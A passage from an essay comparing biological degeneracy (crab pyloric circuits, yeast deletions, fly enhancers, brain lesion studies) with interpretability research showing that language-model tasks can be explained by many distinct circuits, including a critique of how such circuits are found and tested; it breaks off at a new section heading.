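In a 2024 review, Albantakis, Marder, Bernard and colleagues find degeneracy at every level from bacteria to human cognition. They also think it is why individuals in a population can vary enough for the population to evolve. On this view, a theory also has to explain the differences between animals, and describing a single typical circuit is not enough.

For the pyloric rhythm, a better explanation describes the working circuits as a set: how far each parameter can vary, which constraints nearly all the circuits share, and which parameters can vary only together. The weak synapse from LP to PY is a shared constraint. The order of the bursts depends on how the strengths of several synapses compare, so it can't be predicted from the strength of any one of them. The pacemaker group inhibits each of the other neurons through a fast and a slow synapse. Prinz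 and colleagues found circuits in which LP received mostly slow inhibition and PY mostly fast inhibition. In these circuits, PY recovered sooner and fired before LP, which is the wrong order.

Such sets are hard to describe when there are many parameters. *Identifying Crucial Parameter Correlations Maintaining Bursting Activity* reports on about 10.5 million simulated versions of a circuit from the leech heartbeat system. The researchers tried to display the effects of all parameters at once, found this too hard to read, and turned to varying two parameters at a time. This is enough to reveal an L-shaped region, but it may miss a constraint that involves three parameters, just as double knockouts can miss a third substitute gene. The working circuits may also form several separate clusters, which Rathour and Narayanan consider typical of degeneracy.

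*Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* reports that, in a similar pyloric model, the rhythm tolerates changes to the synapses better than changes to the neurons themselves. This fits the earlier database, in which nearly every synapse could take any value but the choice of pacemaker neuron affected the period.

When a function has many solutions, this also changes what researchers can conclude from a gene knockout. Rathour and Narayanan object to the common inference that a function isn't degenerate if it fails when one gene is missing. A degenerate system doesn't have to compensate for every loss. Deleting a gene, like giving the drug that Bernard imagines, may also affect some animals and not others.

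### Two circuits with 4.1 per cent overlap

Researchers who look for circuits in language models generally report one circuit per task. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested whether there is only one. If several circuits explain a behaviour equally well, the behaviour doesn't identify a single circuit. According to Chen and colleagues, Méloux and colleagues formally asked in 2025 whether a fixed behaviour has a unique mechanistic explanation, but only for simple models and tasks.

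Chen and colleagues mostly used GPT-2 small and the task of completing sentences about "Mary" and "John". They treated the model as a graph in which each edge carries the output of one component to another. From the proportions they report, the graph has about 32,500 edges. A circuit, here a selection of edges, had to perform the task with every other edge set to zero. (They call a circuit that works in isolation like this a sheaf.)

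The search assigns an adjustable number l to each edge. A function σ turns l into a value between 0 and 1, which indicates how strongly the search favours keeping the edge. The search then adjusts all the numbers to minimise

L = L_fidelity + λ_s L_sparsity + λ_c L_complete + λ_o L_overlap.

The fidelity term penalises wrong answers and the sparsity term penalises large circuits. The completeness term penalises circuits that leave the rest of the model able to do the task. Chen and colleagues added the last term, which forces a new circuit away from an earlier one, R:

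L_overlap = (1/|E|) Σ σ(l_e), summed over the edges e in R,

where |E| is the total number of edges. The λs set how much each term counts.

With this method they found two circuits, A with 1,158 edges and B with 1,289. Both ranked the right name higher on every test prompt, but they shared 96 of their 2,351 distinct edges, or 4.1 per cent. On each of eight other tasks, two such circuits shared between 5.1 and 11.0 per cent of their edges, and every circuit was at least 91 per cent accurate.

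Most of the variety remains without the overlap term. When Chen and colleagues ran the search 20 times from random starting points without it, the circuits had an average of 987 edges, and only 20 edges occurred in all of them. With the term, the number of shared edges fell to 11. Other search methods were unstable too. ACDC, which removes edges one by one and checks the effect, found different circuits when it went through the heads in a different order. EAP, which estimates the importance of edges from gradients, found different circuits when only the names in the prompts changed.

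The circuits appear to share a common core, although Chen and colleagues conclude that they don't. A and B share 96 edges, about twice the 46 expected from random selections of the same sizes, even though the search penalised overlap. All 20 circuits share 11 edges, whereas 20 random selections of about 1,000 edges each would almost certainly share none. Those 11 edges alone were enough to produce the right name on over 90 per cent of prompts. They resemble the weak synapse in the pyloric circuits, which is narrowly constrained while the other parts vary freely.

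The researchers then reduced these 11 edges to a chain of three, from the input through the first MLP block and one late attention head to the output. The chain alone was right on 86.7 per cent of prompts. Removing the three edges from the circuits they had already found lowered average accuracy to 52.3 per cent, close to guessing. A new search that couldn't use these edges found no circuit with accuracy above 80 per cent.

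Chen and colleagues still deny that the chain is indispensable, because they found accurate circuits without it after separating the prompts by word order. But separating the prompts makes the task easier. The right name always comes first in one word order and second in the other, so a circuit that handles only one order can copy the name from a fixed position without detecting which name occurs twice. The new circuits may therefore solve a different problem.

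Another result supports their view more directly. In the otherwise intact model, removing any one of the three edges left accuracy at 99.8 per cent or higher, but removing any two lowered it to about 31 per cent, well below guessing. It is hard to see why removing a second edge does further damage, because the edges form a chain and removing one already breaks it. The further damage presumably involves other routes through the same components.

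### What works alone may not be what the model does

Wang and colleagues had found that the attention head in the three-edge chain lowers the logit of the right name in the intact model, so it is odd that this head can almost produce the right answer alone. The likely reason is that the chain gives the head the information it copies but not the information that determines where it attends. The head would then attend equally to all the words and lower the logit of every name. "John" occurs twice and "Mary" once, so the logit of "John" would fall further, leaving "Mary" with the higher one. If this is right, the chain does the task by a method that the intact model doesn't use, because in the intact model the head attends mainly to "Mary".

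Chen and colleagues argue that their circuits differ from backup heads because several of them are present and active in normal operation and each supports the task independently. All the edges of both circuits are active when the whole model runs, but it is less clear that the circuits are independent. If they were, either one should have been able to do the task without the other. When the team removed A's edges, however, the model chose the right name on only 46.2 per cent of prompts, although 93 per cent of B's edges remained. Removing B had almost the same effect.

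The failure may occur because both circuits need some of the 96 shared edges, or because B works only when the rest of the model is silent and can't interfere with it. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by removing all of A except the shared edges. If the model then recovered, the shared edges would be the reason for the failure. The search method also makes independent routes hard to find, because its completeness term favours circuits whose removal ruins the task.

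### How the tolerance sets the number of solutions

Suppose the wrong name starts one logit ahead, and ten edges then each add 0.5 to the right name's margin, for a full margin of −1 + 10 × 0.5 = 4. The number of circuits that explain this margin depends heavily on how much of it they have to reproduce.

| Requirement | Edges in the smallest circuit | Number of such circuits | Lowest overlap between two of them |
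|---|---|---|---|
| The right name is ahead | 3 | 120 | 0 per cent |
| The margin is at least 3.5 | 9 | 10 | 80 per cent |
| The margin is exactly 4 | 10 | 1 | none to compare |

The model does the same thing in every row, which is to add ten equal contributions. The 120 small circuits are not 120 mechanisms. They exist because the loosest requirement ignores most of the margin. A description of the whole set, namely that the edges are interchangeable and any three are enough to put the right name ahead, is both shorter and more accurate than any single circuit. (The example can't account for everything in GPT-2, since removing three of its ten edges would leave the right name well ahead.)

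Chen and colleagues use a similar idea to prove that circuits with little overlap must exist under certain assumptions. If the model's chosen token leads by at least γ, and a circuit changes no logit by more than δ, then the token still leads by at least γ − 2δ, so the choice stays the same if δ is less than half of γ. The number of ways to choose 1,000 edges from 32,500 has more than 1,900 digits, so many different selections add up to nearly the same logits. The proof leaves out normalisation and assumes that the effects of edges add up linearly near the model's normal operation. It also shows only that the circuits exist, and we can't tell from counting selections whether the model has alternative ways to do the task.

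The same study contains direct evidence that a stricter requirement makes circuits more alike. The researchers used a method called edge pruning to repeat the search under two definitions of success. For "Mary" and "John", the lowest overlap between any two circuits was 6.4 per cent when a circuit only had to get the task right, and 34 per cent when it had to match the model's probabilities for the whole vocabulary. On a task about documenting computer code, the lowest overlap rose from 10.9 to 34.4 per cent. Chen and colleagues treat the higher agreement as a side effect of preserving output that is irrelevant to the task. It may equally mean that the looser definition accepted circuits that don't do what the model does.

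In *ApproxBrain*'s simulation of fly walking, raising the permitted error from 0.05 to 0.10 likewise admitted more circuits. Each has nearly 150 neurons, but the search always had to keep 145 input and motor neurons, so the circuits differ only in which three or four other neurons they include. One alternative replaces a single neuron of the original circuit with another, which increases the average error from 0.017 to 0.078. Deleting the neuron without a replacement increases it to 0.912. The replacement is therefore a partial substitute, and whether it counts as a solution depends on the permitted error.

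Whether a circuit passes also depends on whether the tolerance applies to the average error or to every case. Across 32 random variations of the simulation, the original circuit had a low average error, but its worst error was 0.332, so it would fail if every variation had to stay within 0.05. Of the circuits tested, only the original with the substitute neuron added would pass, with a worst error of 0.004.

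Definitions of a biological function can differ in kind as well as degree. Some neurons in the hippocampus resonate, responding most strongly to input at a certain frequency. Rathour and Narayanan explain that either of two kinds of ion channel can produce resonance, and that a neuron with both stops resonating only when it loses both. The channels are therefore alternatives if the function is to resonate at all, but not necessarily if it is to resonate at a particular frequency.

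A stricter requirement reduces the number of solutions, but it doesn't always bring them closer together. In the pyloric database, adding the measurements from lobsters cut the number of accepted circuits to a ninth, yet six of the seven synapses still covered the full range. More recently, *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* required simulated pyloric circuits to match the typical timing of real ones. This left only one type of rhythm, but seven of the 15 parameters still covered more than 94 per cent of their permitted range. In such cases, a loose standard can't be the only cause of the variety.

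### Different systems or different descriptions

Some of the solutions in this research belong to separate systems, while others are selections from a single system.

| Work | What the solutions are | Where they exist |
|---|---|---|
| Prinz and colleagues | settings of neurons and synapses | separate simulated circuits |
| Golowasch and colleagues | conductances of one identified neuron | different animals, and separate simulated neurons |
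| Huang and colleagues | trained recurrent networks | separate networks |
| Chen and colleagues | sets of edges | one trained language model |
| *ApproxBrain* | sets of neurons | one simulated nervous system |

Two crabs with different conductances are two solutions, since no crab has both sets of values. Circuits A and B, however, are always both present in one model with one set of weights, so they may be two incomplete descriptions of one larger computation. Their low overlap doesn't show that the model does the task in two ways, just as the 120 circuits in the example don't show that it has 120 ways to add.

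Differences between models trained separately for the same task are the closest counterpart to differences between animals. Paclet and Duprat cite Huang and colleagues (2025), who measured degeneracy across trained recurrent networks, partly by comparing how much the networks' responses vary on inputs unlike those in training. Such work can show whether separate training runs lead to different solutions, which studying circuits in a single copy of GPT-2 can't.

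Averaging also fails for separately trained models. For example, two small networks can each have two units. In one network, the first unit responds to "Mary" and the second to "John", and in the other the roles are reversed. Both networks distinguish the names perfectly, but if we average their weights, each unit responds equally to both names and the averaged network can't distinguish them. Circuits from one model don't have this problem, because an edge has the same weight in every circuit that contains it. This may be why the edges common to 20 circuits still worked, whereas the average of 164 working neurons did not.

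Averaging over prompts can mislead even within one model. If a model uses one component for some prompts and a different component for others, each will seem moderately important on average, though neither is moderately important for any single prompt. Plotting the two components' effects against each other, with one point per prompt, would reveal this, just as plotting sodium against potassium revealed the L shape.

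Biologists learned to be careful about generalising from individuals. *Individual Variability, Statistics, and the Resilience of Nervous Systems* describes how early researchers assumed that one clear example of a connection between two identified neurons held for the whole species. As a result, some wiring diagrams from 60 or 70 years ago probably rest on one or two observations. The circuit for "Mary" and "John" similarly comes from one trained model. It may describe that model accurately and still be a poor guide to others, including a second GPT-2 small trained from a different random start.

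Successful models alone aren't enough to find the constraints that hold across models. Prinz and colleagues could tell that the synapse from LP to PY has to be weak because they had simulated millions of circuits in which it was strong, and almost none of these had the right rhythm. The circuit searches remove edges from a trained model but never strengthen them, so they can't show that a connection has to stay weak. To find such a constraint, researchers would have to increase individual weights as well as remove them, or compare successful training runs with ones that failed to learn the task.

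## Changing the conditions to see whether equivalent parts really differ

Two circuits that give the same answer may be different mechanisms or two descriptions of one mechanism. Changing the conditions can help show which. By Whitacre's definition, degenerate parts should behave differently under some conditions, while exact duplicates should always behave alike.

To show that two parts differ, we need a condition in which losing one has a different effect from losing the other. Finding a condition in which losing a part does harm isn't enough, because that can happen even when the parts are identical. For example, a boat with two identical engines can lose one on a calm lake without trouble but still need both against a strong current, where one can't provide enough power.

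### Yeast in more than a thousand assays

The many silent knockouts in yeast have no measurable effect on growth in rich medium, a broth that supplies most of what the cells need. In *The chemical genomic portrait of yeast* (2008), Hillenmeyer and colleagues tested whether these genes matter in other conditions. They ran 1,144 assays, exposing deletion strains to a chemical or an environmental stress and measuring how well each strain grew. They found that 97 per cent of the deletions had a measurable effect in at least one assay. They infer that nearly every gene is necessary for optimal growth in some condition.

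Most silent knockouts are therefore silent only in the usual laboratory medium, but another gene doesn't necessarily compensate for each lost gene there. Cells don't need a gene for making an amino acid when the medium already contains that amino acid, so they can lose the gene without compensating for it.

Where a substitute does exist, a chemical may reveal it by disabling it. *Chemical-genetic profile analysis of five inhibitory compounds in yeast* describes this as a "double hit", in which the deletion removes one pathway and the chemical blocks another that overlaps with it. The experiment is in effect a double knockout, and it also indicates that the pathways aren't copies of each other, because a chemical that blocked both would harm normal cells too.

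Identical copies can also produce condition-dependent effects. The assays used two collections of strains, all with two sets of chromosomes. Each strain in one collection lacked both copies of a gene, and each strain in the other lacked only one. If a strain with one remaining copy grows poorly under stress, the cell needs more of the gene's product than one copy supplies, even though the copies are the same. The 97 per cent figure covers both collections, so we can't use it to work out how many genes have a substitute of a different kind.

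Running more assays also produces more false positives. If a test gives a false alarm once in a thousand times, 1,000 independent tests will flag 63 per cent of strains at least once, even if no deletion has any effect. Researchers who ablate a component under many kinds of prompt face the same problem, and need to use a stricter threshold or repeat each test that gives a positive result.

### Shadow enhancers and canalisation

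An enhancer is a stretch of DNA that increases a gene's activity in certain cells when proteins called transcription factors bind to it. *Mechanisms of mutational robustness in transcriptional regulation* cites an analysis that found at least two enhancers for each of 434 genes in one type of fruit fly cell, and more than five for 203 of those genes. Sometimes a gene needs all its enhancers. In other cases, an enhancer far from the gene, called a shadow enhancer, drives activity in much the same cells as one nearby and seems dispensable.

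In *Phenotypic robustness conferred by apparently redundant transcriptional enhancers*, Frankel, Davis and colleagues (2010) tested whether apparently redundant enhancers protect development against disturbance. They studied *shavenbaby*, a gene that makes skin cells in fly larvae grow tiny hairs. Three known enhancers together reproduce the gene's whole pattern of activity in the skin. The team found two more, Z and DG2, which are active in some of the same cells. They then bred flies that lacked both Z and DG2.

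At 25 °C, the best temperature for the embryos, flies without Z and DG2 had only slightly fewer of the fine hairs. The researchers then raised embryos at 17 and 32 °C, close to the limits of survival, and counted the hairs on ten larvae of each strain at each temperature. Control flies had about the same number at all three temperatures, but flies without Z and DG2 had many fewer hairs at both extremes.

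The steady number in the control flies is an example of canalisation, the buffering of development so that it reaches the same result despite changes in the environment or in other genes. *Partially Redundant Enhancers Cooperatively Maintain Mammalian Expression Above a Critical Functional Threshold* credits the concept to Waddington and presents spare enhancers as one way it could work. Frankel and colleagues also found buffering against genetic changes. They removed one of the two copies of *wingless*, a gene the hairs need, and at 25 °C this made a large difference only to flies that also lacked Z and DG2.

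To check that the missing enhancers were responsible, they put Z, attached to a working copy of the *shavenbaby* sequence, on another chromosome. At the extreme temperatures, this fully restored the hairs on the side of the larva, where Z is strongly active, but restored few or none higher up, where Z is mostly inactive. The loss of DG2 probably explains the missing hairs there, but the team didn't put DG2 back to confirm it.

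They propose that Z protects the hairs simply by adding to the gene's total output. Suppose a cell needs 60 units of output to grow a hair, the three known enhancers supply 80, and the other two supply 30.

| | Best temperature | Extreme temperature (output falls by 40 per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| All five enhancers | 110, hair grows | 66, hair grows |
| Without Z and DG2 | 80, hair grows | 48, no hair |

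In this example, removing any other 30 units would have the same effect. The temperature test shows that the extra enhancers are useful, but not that they respond to heat or cold differently from the other three. To test for such a difference, researchers would have to delete enough of the other enhancers to remove about the same amount of output, then compare the damage at each temperature. There is better evidence that Z and the other enhancers differ in where they act, because adding Z saved the hairs in one place and not in another.

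Simple addition may not be the whole explanation either, because each enhancer may also help the others work. Frankel and colleagues argued that Z doesn't need close contact with the gene's other enhancers, since it works from another chromosome. But Tsai, Alves and Crocker (2019), in *Multi-enhancer transcriptional hubs confer phenotypic robustness*, note that active *shavenbaby* enhancers on different chromosomes tend to gather in the same place. They suggest that these clusters keep the local concentration of transcription factors high. When they deleted one enhancer, embryos raised at a higher temperature grew fewer hairs, and the researchers measured less of one transcription factor and less output from the gene.

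Mice show a similar pattern. In *Enhancer redundancy provides phenotypic robustness in mammalian development* (2018), Osterwalder and colleagues deleted ten limb enhancers one at a time and saw no obvious limb abnormalities. Abnormalities did appear when they deleted two enhancers of the same gene, or a single enhancer whose target gene was already less active than normal. This again suggests that total output matters, and shows that genetic background can serve as the changed condition.

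### Crab circuits in the heat

Heat can also reveal differences between whole circuits that look equivalent. The pyloric circuit works with many combinations of settings, and warming changes its ion channels and synapses by different amounts. Settings that balance one another at one temperature may therefore fail to do so at another.

Tang and colleagues tested this in *Robustness of a rhythmic circuit to short- and long-term temperature changes* (2012). They kept crabs at 7, 11 or 19 °C for at least three weeks and then warmed the isolated ganglion. Between 11 and 23 °C, the relative timing of the neurons was much the same in all three groups. At higher temperatures, the timing varied more between animals and the rhythm eventually broke down, but it returned when the ganglion cooled.

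Haddad and Marder (2018) showed in *Circuit Robustness to Temperature Perturbation Is Altered by Neuromodulators* that the chemical environment affects how much heat the rhythm can withstand. The rhythm became less stable without the inputs that normally supply neuromodulators. Adding proctolin made it more robust, and serotonin made it less robust. The animals again differed considerably.

These differences are good evidence that circuits with the same normal rhythm can differ underneath, but they don't show which settings differ. To find that out, researchers would have to measure both the conductances and the response to heat in the same animals. The experiment compares individuals, so its counterpart in language models is to give unusual prompts to separately trained models that agree on ordinary ones.

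### Seventy-five circuits for one copying task

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, applied a test of this kind to circuits within single models. They changed how common the words in the prompt were and kept the task the same. Each prompt had a five-word prefix, a target word, ten unrelated words, and the prefix again, after which the model should predict the target.

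The researchers sorted words by how often they occur in the Pythia models' training text. They formed four bands, from low to very high frequency, with 703 words each and the same mix of word lengths. A fifth condition mixed the bands and favoured common words. For each condition they drew three sets of prompts and extracted one circuit per set from each of five Pythia models, which have 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. This gave 75 circuits. All the models except the smallest were at least 92.9 per cent accurate on the task in every band.

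They extracted the circuits with ACDC, which removes edges that hardly affect the output. To test an edge, they replaced the activity it carried with the corresponding activity from a prompt that had random words in place of the second prefix.

At first the circuits seemed to specialise. In all five models, circuits from the same band shared more edges than circuits from different bands. In the four larger models, circuits for rare words were bigger. In the largest model, circuits from the two lower bands scored 92.1 per cent on common words, but circuits from the two higher bands scored only 71.7 per cent on rare words. These results could suggest that the model copies rare and common words by different mechanisms.

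However, the structural difference was small. In the largest model, two circuits from the same band shared 38.5 per cent of their distinct edges, compared with 36.6 per cent for circuits from different bands. Repeating the extraction changed the overlap by about as much as changing the band did.

### The transfer test

Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore tested each circuit on words from the other bands. Average accuracy was only 0.02 to 0.03 lower than on the circuit's own band. To examine the edges themselves, they began with a core of edges selected in all five conditions, then added the edges they describe as specific to one band. They compared how much this improved accuracy on that band and on the others:

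transfer efficiency = average gain in the other conditions / gain in the edges' own condition.

A value of 1 means the edges help equally everywhere, while a value near 0 means they help only where the search found them.

| | 70M | 160M | 410M | 1B | 1.4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the core alone, compared with the full circuit | 71% | 67% | 53% | 45% | 14% |
| Gain in the edges' own condition | 0.122 | 0.304 | 0.450 | 0.513 | 0.756 |
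| Gain in the other conditions | 0.099 | 0.282 | 0.434 | 0.485 | 0.733 |
| Transfer efficiency | 0.81 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.97 |

Random sets of the same number of edges improved accuracy by at most 0.028. The edges labelled as specific to one band therefore do improve accuracy, but by nearly the same amount for every band.

To two decimal places, the gain in the edges' own condition equals the whole gap between the core and the full circuit in every model. We would expect this if the researchers had added all the circuit's remaining edges, including those that several bands share. But it is hard to reconcile with their finding that edges selected in only one condition add almost nothing once the widely shared edges are present. If the added sets did include shared edges, the ratio is weaker evidence about edges unique to a band than the researchers claim. The tests of whole circuits don't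 have this problem, and they support the same conclusion.

Requiring an edge to appear in all five conditions was too strict. When the researchers kept edges that appeared in at least three, they closed at least 99 per cent of the gap between the smaller core and the full circuit in models above 70 million parameters. In the largest model, this raised accuracy from about 0.12 to nearly 0.88. The shared core includes most of the heads that carry out the known copying mechanism, in which one head marks what preceded each word and a later head uses that mark to find the word to copy.

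The edges unique to a condition were also unstable, with 87 to 93 per cent of them appearing in only one of the three extractions for that condition. In the largest model, only 21 to 27 per cent of all edges appeared in all three extractions from a band. Yet circuits performed about equally well on each other's extraction prompts. Bayat Makou and colleagues call this phantom specialisation, a difference in structure without a matching difference in function.

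Circuits with similar average accuracy could still succeed on different prompts, so the researchers also compared them prompt by prompt. In models above 70 million parameters, pairs of circuits were both right or both wrong on 78 to 93 per cent of prompts. Pairs from different bands matched slightly more often than pairs from the same band. Circuits found with EAP-IG, a gradient-based search, had quite different edges but also showed no consistent advantage on their own band.

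### How strong the evidence is

In another experiment, the researchers took the residual stream at the last position from a run on one prompt and inserted it into a run on another. In the four larger models, the output followed the inserted activity at least 94 per cent of the time, whether or not the two prompts came from the same band. They take this as causal evidence that the internal representations are interchangeable. But they report the result for the layer where it was strongest, layer 23 of 24 in one model and layer 11 of 12 in another. By then the residual stream may already contain the answer. Inserting a finished answer would change the output however the model had computed it, so this experiment is weak evidence that the earlier computation was the same.

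The results also depend somewhat on the type of ablation. Edges had a small but statistically reliable advantage of 0.016 to 0.029 on their own band when the researchers replaced the ablated activity with activity from altered prompts. The advantage was no longer significant when they replaced it with average activity, which they take as a sign that the advantage was an artefact. In the largest model, though, the gain with averages was 0.141 on the edges' own band and 0.093 on the others, a transfer efficiency of only 66 per cent. This estimate is imprecise because the core hardly worked under this ablation, but it doesn't show that the advantage is zero.

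Rare and common words still differed inside the model in the word-frequency experiment. The model's prediction settled after 78 to 90 per cent of the layers for rare words and 61 to 72 per cent for common ones, so the same copying mechanism can apparently take effect at different depths. ACDC also keeps or removes each edge for all positions in the prompt at once, so it could miss a difference in the positions where the edge matters.

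Bayat Makou and colleagues repeated the main tests on a grammatical task in which the model chooses "is" or "are". Edges again transferred well between bands, with an efficiency of 0.94 to 0.99. But rare words no longer had consistently larger circuits, and in four of the five models the circuits for common words transferred better. The uneven transfer in the copying task is therefore probably not a general effect of rare words. It may have arisen because the circuits for rare words were larger and contained most of the edges in the other circuits.

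### Two planted rules

A test that never finds different mechanisms would be of little use, so the researchers trained ten small transformers to follow one of two rules, depending on the first word of the prompt. One rule was to find an earlier occurrence of a word and copy what followed it. The other was to ignore the rest of the prompt and look up the answer in a table memorised during training.

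Seven models learned both rules. Before extracting any circuits, the researchers checked whether the rules used different components. In six models, ablating the attention heads in the last three layers damaged the copying but not the memorised answers, and ablating the MLP blocks in those layers did the reverse. The researchers used only these six in the main test.

The same procedure that found no specialisation by word frequency clearly separated the two rules. Repeated circuits for one rule shared 79 per cent of their distinct edges and worked almost perfectly on one another's prompts. Circuits for different rules shared 21 per cent, compared with about 14 per cent expected from their sizes. Their average accuracy on the other rule was 0.58, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing between the two rules' answers. Transfer efficiency was −0.06, so edges specific to one rule did not help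 with the other.

This control makes the negative result for word frequency much more convincing. But the planted rules are easy to tell apart because they rely on different kinds of component and give different answers, so the control doesn't show that the procedure would detect two similar mechanisms that usually agree.

### Why coarse tests make circuits look better

A circuit consists of selected edges, but researchers often evaluate it by keeping every outgoing edge from any component that has at least one selected edge. If a head sends its output to fifty later components and the circuit includes one of these connections, the test keeps all fifty, so the result may depend on connections that aren't in the circuit.

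Bayat Makou and colleagues tested the core of edges shared by all five conditions. In the largest model, these edges alone reached an accuracy of only about 0.12, but the coarse test, which keeps every edge of the selected components, raised it by 0.85. In the smallest model, the increase was 0.22. Someone using the coarse test would conclude that the core was nearly a complete explanation in the largest model. The coarse test also hides differences between circuits, because two circuits that select different edges from the same components become identical when it keeps all of those components' edges.

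Under the stricter test, many sets of edges do the task about equally well. Bayat Makou and colleagues distinguish three possible reasons. The search may be unstable, one computation may have many adequate descriptions, or the model may contain several independent pathways. Their evidence supports the first two and is compatible with the third, which is closest to degeneracy in biology. To establish the third, they would have to remove several candidate circuits in different combinations.

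### Prompt templates that change the circuit

In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) reach a different conclusion about the sentences with "Mary" and "John". They traced a separate circuit for each prompt and found that the circuits fall into groups by sentence structure.

The circuit-tracing method ACC++ starts from a head that attends to a particular word. It splits the head's input into contributions from earlier components, each along one direction that the head's weights can read. It then removes the most influential contributions one by one until attention to that word falls below a threshold. The removed contributions become the edges of the circuit, and the method repeats the process for the heads that produced them. This requires one run of the model per prompt, with no altered prompts or search from random starting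 points.

The researchers varied the order of the names and used 15 wordings. In GPT-2 small, the circuits formed two groups, one for each order of the names, and the wording made little difference. In Pythia-160M, they formed a larger number of smaller groups, based on the wording. Much of the apparent variety among circuits may therefore come from averaging over different kinds of prompt.

The groups in GPT-2 share many components, but two circuits can contain the same head and use it differently. One name-mover head received very different signals depending on whether the right name came first or second. When it came second, as in "John and Mary went to the store; John gave a drink to", four earlier heads marked "Mary" with a signal that Franco and colleagues describe as "second item in a parallel pair". When it came first, the name-mover head relied on more general cues about repeated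 structure.

They found a similar pattern in a multilingual model given the task in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese. The circuits separated first by the order of the names and then, less sharply, by language. More closely related languages tended to have more similar circuits, but four languages give only six pairs to compare.

One language model described the signals, and another judged whether the descriptions fitted examples. By this test, 63 per cent of the signals in GPT-2 small had a description that worked better than chance. The descriptions are useful hypotheses, but Franco and colleagues accept that they aren't conclusive.

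The two studies don't directly contradict each other. Changing the frequency of words doesn't change the copying rule, whereas reversing two names can make a new cue available, such as which name comes second. The methods also differ. ACDC identifies edges that matter over a set of prompts, while ACC++ identifies the signals behind attention in one prompt. The main difference in the evidence is that Franco and colleagues don't run a transfer test. They show that the signals differ systematically, but not whether signals from one group would work in the other.

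Researchers could test whether there are two mechanisms by removing the "second item" signal from prompts with each order of the names. If the signal matters for only one order, they could then insert the signals from one order into prompts with the other. If the name mover still found the right name, the signals would be interchangeable despite their different descriptions. If it failed, the case for two mechanisms would be much stronger.

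### When to call two pathways different mechanisms

We should call two structurally different pathways different mechanisms only if removing or exchanging them has different effects in some condition, and if that difference is larger than the difference between repeated extractions from the same condition. It should also persist when we change the ablation method.

The evidence that two parts differ is most convincing when removing A does harm in one condition but not in another, and removing B does the opposite. A simply contributing more than B couldn't explain that reversal. The two planted rules show it. The *shavenbaby* experiments can't, because the researchers removed the enhancers Z and DG2 but never compared this with an equivalent loss of the other three.

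Failing to find a difference is weaker evidence than finding one. If two circuits behave alike in five conditions chosen at random from a larger set, we can be 95 per cent confident only that they differ in less than about 45 per cent of the set, since 0.55⁵ is about 0.05. Testing five bands of word frequency would tell us even less about prompts in general, because the bands vary only one property. In the yeast assays, most deletions that looked harmless in the standard medium had an effect in another condition.

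Testing more conditions helps, but it is more efficient to choose conditions in which the proposed mechanisms should give different answers. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) describes a type of prompt that could do this. The sentence begins "When John and Mary went to the store", then mentions Mary twice more before "John gave a drink to", so "Mary" occurs three times and "John" twice. A mechanism that discards the most repeated name should answer "John", while one that picks the second name in the opening pair should answer "Mary". The usual prompt repeats only "John", so both mechanisms would answer "Mary", and no number of such prompts could distinguish them.

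## From parallel pathways to one act of reasoning

Testing a model on many prompts shows what it can do and in how many ways, but not which way produced a particular answer. Bayat Makou and colleagues point out that a circuit can match the model well on average and still fail on individual inputs. Neuroscientists have the same difficulty because people can often do a task in more than one way, and a correct response doesn't reveal which one they used.

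### Active areas and necessary areas

Neuroscientists use two main kinds of evidence to link parts of the human brain to tasks. Brain imaging shows which areas become more active during a task. Lesions (areas damaged by a stroke or another injury) show which areas people need for it. According to *How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region*, researchers once hoped that combining the two would identify the areas necessary and sufficient for each task.

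Brain imaging and studies of brain damage don't always point to the same areas. *Delineating Necessary and Sufficient Neural Systems with Functional Imaging Studies* (Price, Mummery and Moore, 1999) examined a task in which people judge how similar things are in meaning. In healthy people, the task activated left temporal, parietal and inferior frontal areas, but the deficits cited from earlier work followed damage to the temporal and parietal areas. An area can therefore be active in a task without being necessary for it.

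Both methods can fail when there is degeneracy, as Price and Friston argued in *Degeneracy and cognitive anatomy* (2002). Suppose either of two brain systems, A or B, is enough for a task. If healthy people activate both, a scan shows one large set of active areas but doesn't show that they form two alternative systems. A patient who has lost only A still performs normally because B remains, so studying such patients doesn't reveal the alternatives either. *Modules and brain mapping* (2011) calls the original hope misguided because a task may have no necessary area.

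*Degenerate neuronal systems sustaining cognitive functions* (2004) adds that one of the alternatives may stay latent while the other does the task. Different people may also depend on different systems, because their brains developed differently or changed after an injury. The table shows what we would expect in each case.

| What the task requires | Active in healthy people | Only A damaged | Only B damaged | Both damaged |
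|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A, perhaps also B | impaired | normal | impaired |
| A and B together | A and B | impaired | impaired | impaired |
| Either one, and both are active | A and B | normal | normal | impaired |
| Either one, and B is latent | A | normal | normal | impaired |
| A in some people, B in others | A or B, depending on the person | some people impaired | the other people impaired | everyone impaired |

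If damage to system A impairs a task, the patient needed A, but A may not be sufficient. If performance stays normal, the patient can now do without A, but may have used it for the task before the damage. If the task fails only when both A and a second system, B, are damaged, either one is probably enough. *Degeneracy and Redundancy in Active Inference* calls this need for a combination of lesions a hallmark of degeneracy.

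Damage has the same effects whether B is normally active or latent, so researchers need to measure activity to tell which it is. An active area may still contribute nothing.

Price and Friston therefore propose alternating between the methods. If a scan of healthy people shows only A, researchers can look for patients who have lost A and can still do the task, then scan those patients to find B. Studying patients who have lost both can show whether B preserved the ability.

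A lesion can also measurably change brain activity when performance is normal. *Modules and brain mapping* describes a patient with damage to the left putamen, a structure deep in the brain. When the patient read successfully, a motor area that helps control speech was less active than normal, but its activity was normal when the patient named objects. This suggests that the putamen normally drives the motor area during reading, even though the patient could read without this input.

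Patients with the right combination of damage are hard to find. If a fifth of patients have damage to system A and, independently, a fifth have damage to system B, the probability of an impairment is 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.36 when the task needs both systems, but only 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 when either is enough. *Modules and brain mapping* gives an example with only three patients. One had damage to the left putamen, the left insula and the left parietal cortex, and read poorly. The other two had damage to only some of these regions and read normally. The proposed explanation is that one reading pathway runs through the parietal cortex and another through the putamen and insula. That is plausible, but the patient who read poorly also had the most extensive damage. A fairer comparison would include a patient with equally extensive damage confined to one pathway.

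### Forty-three readers

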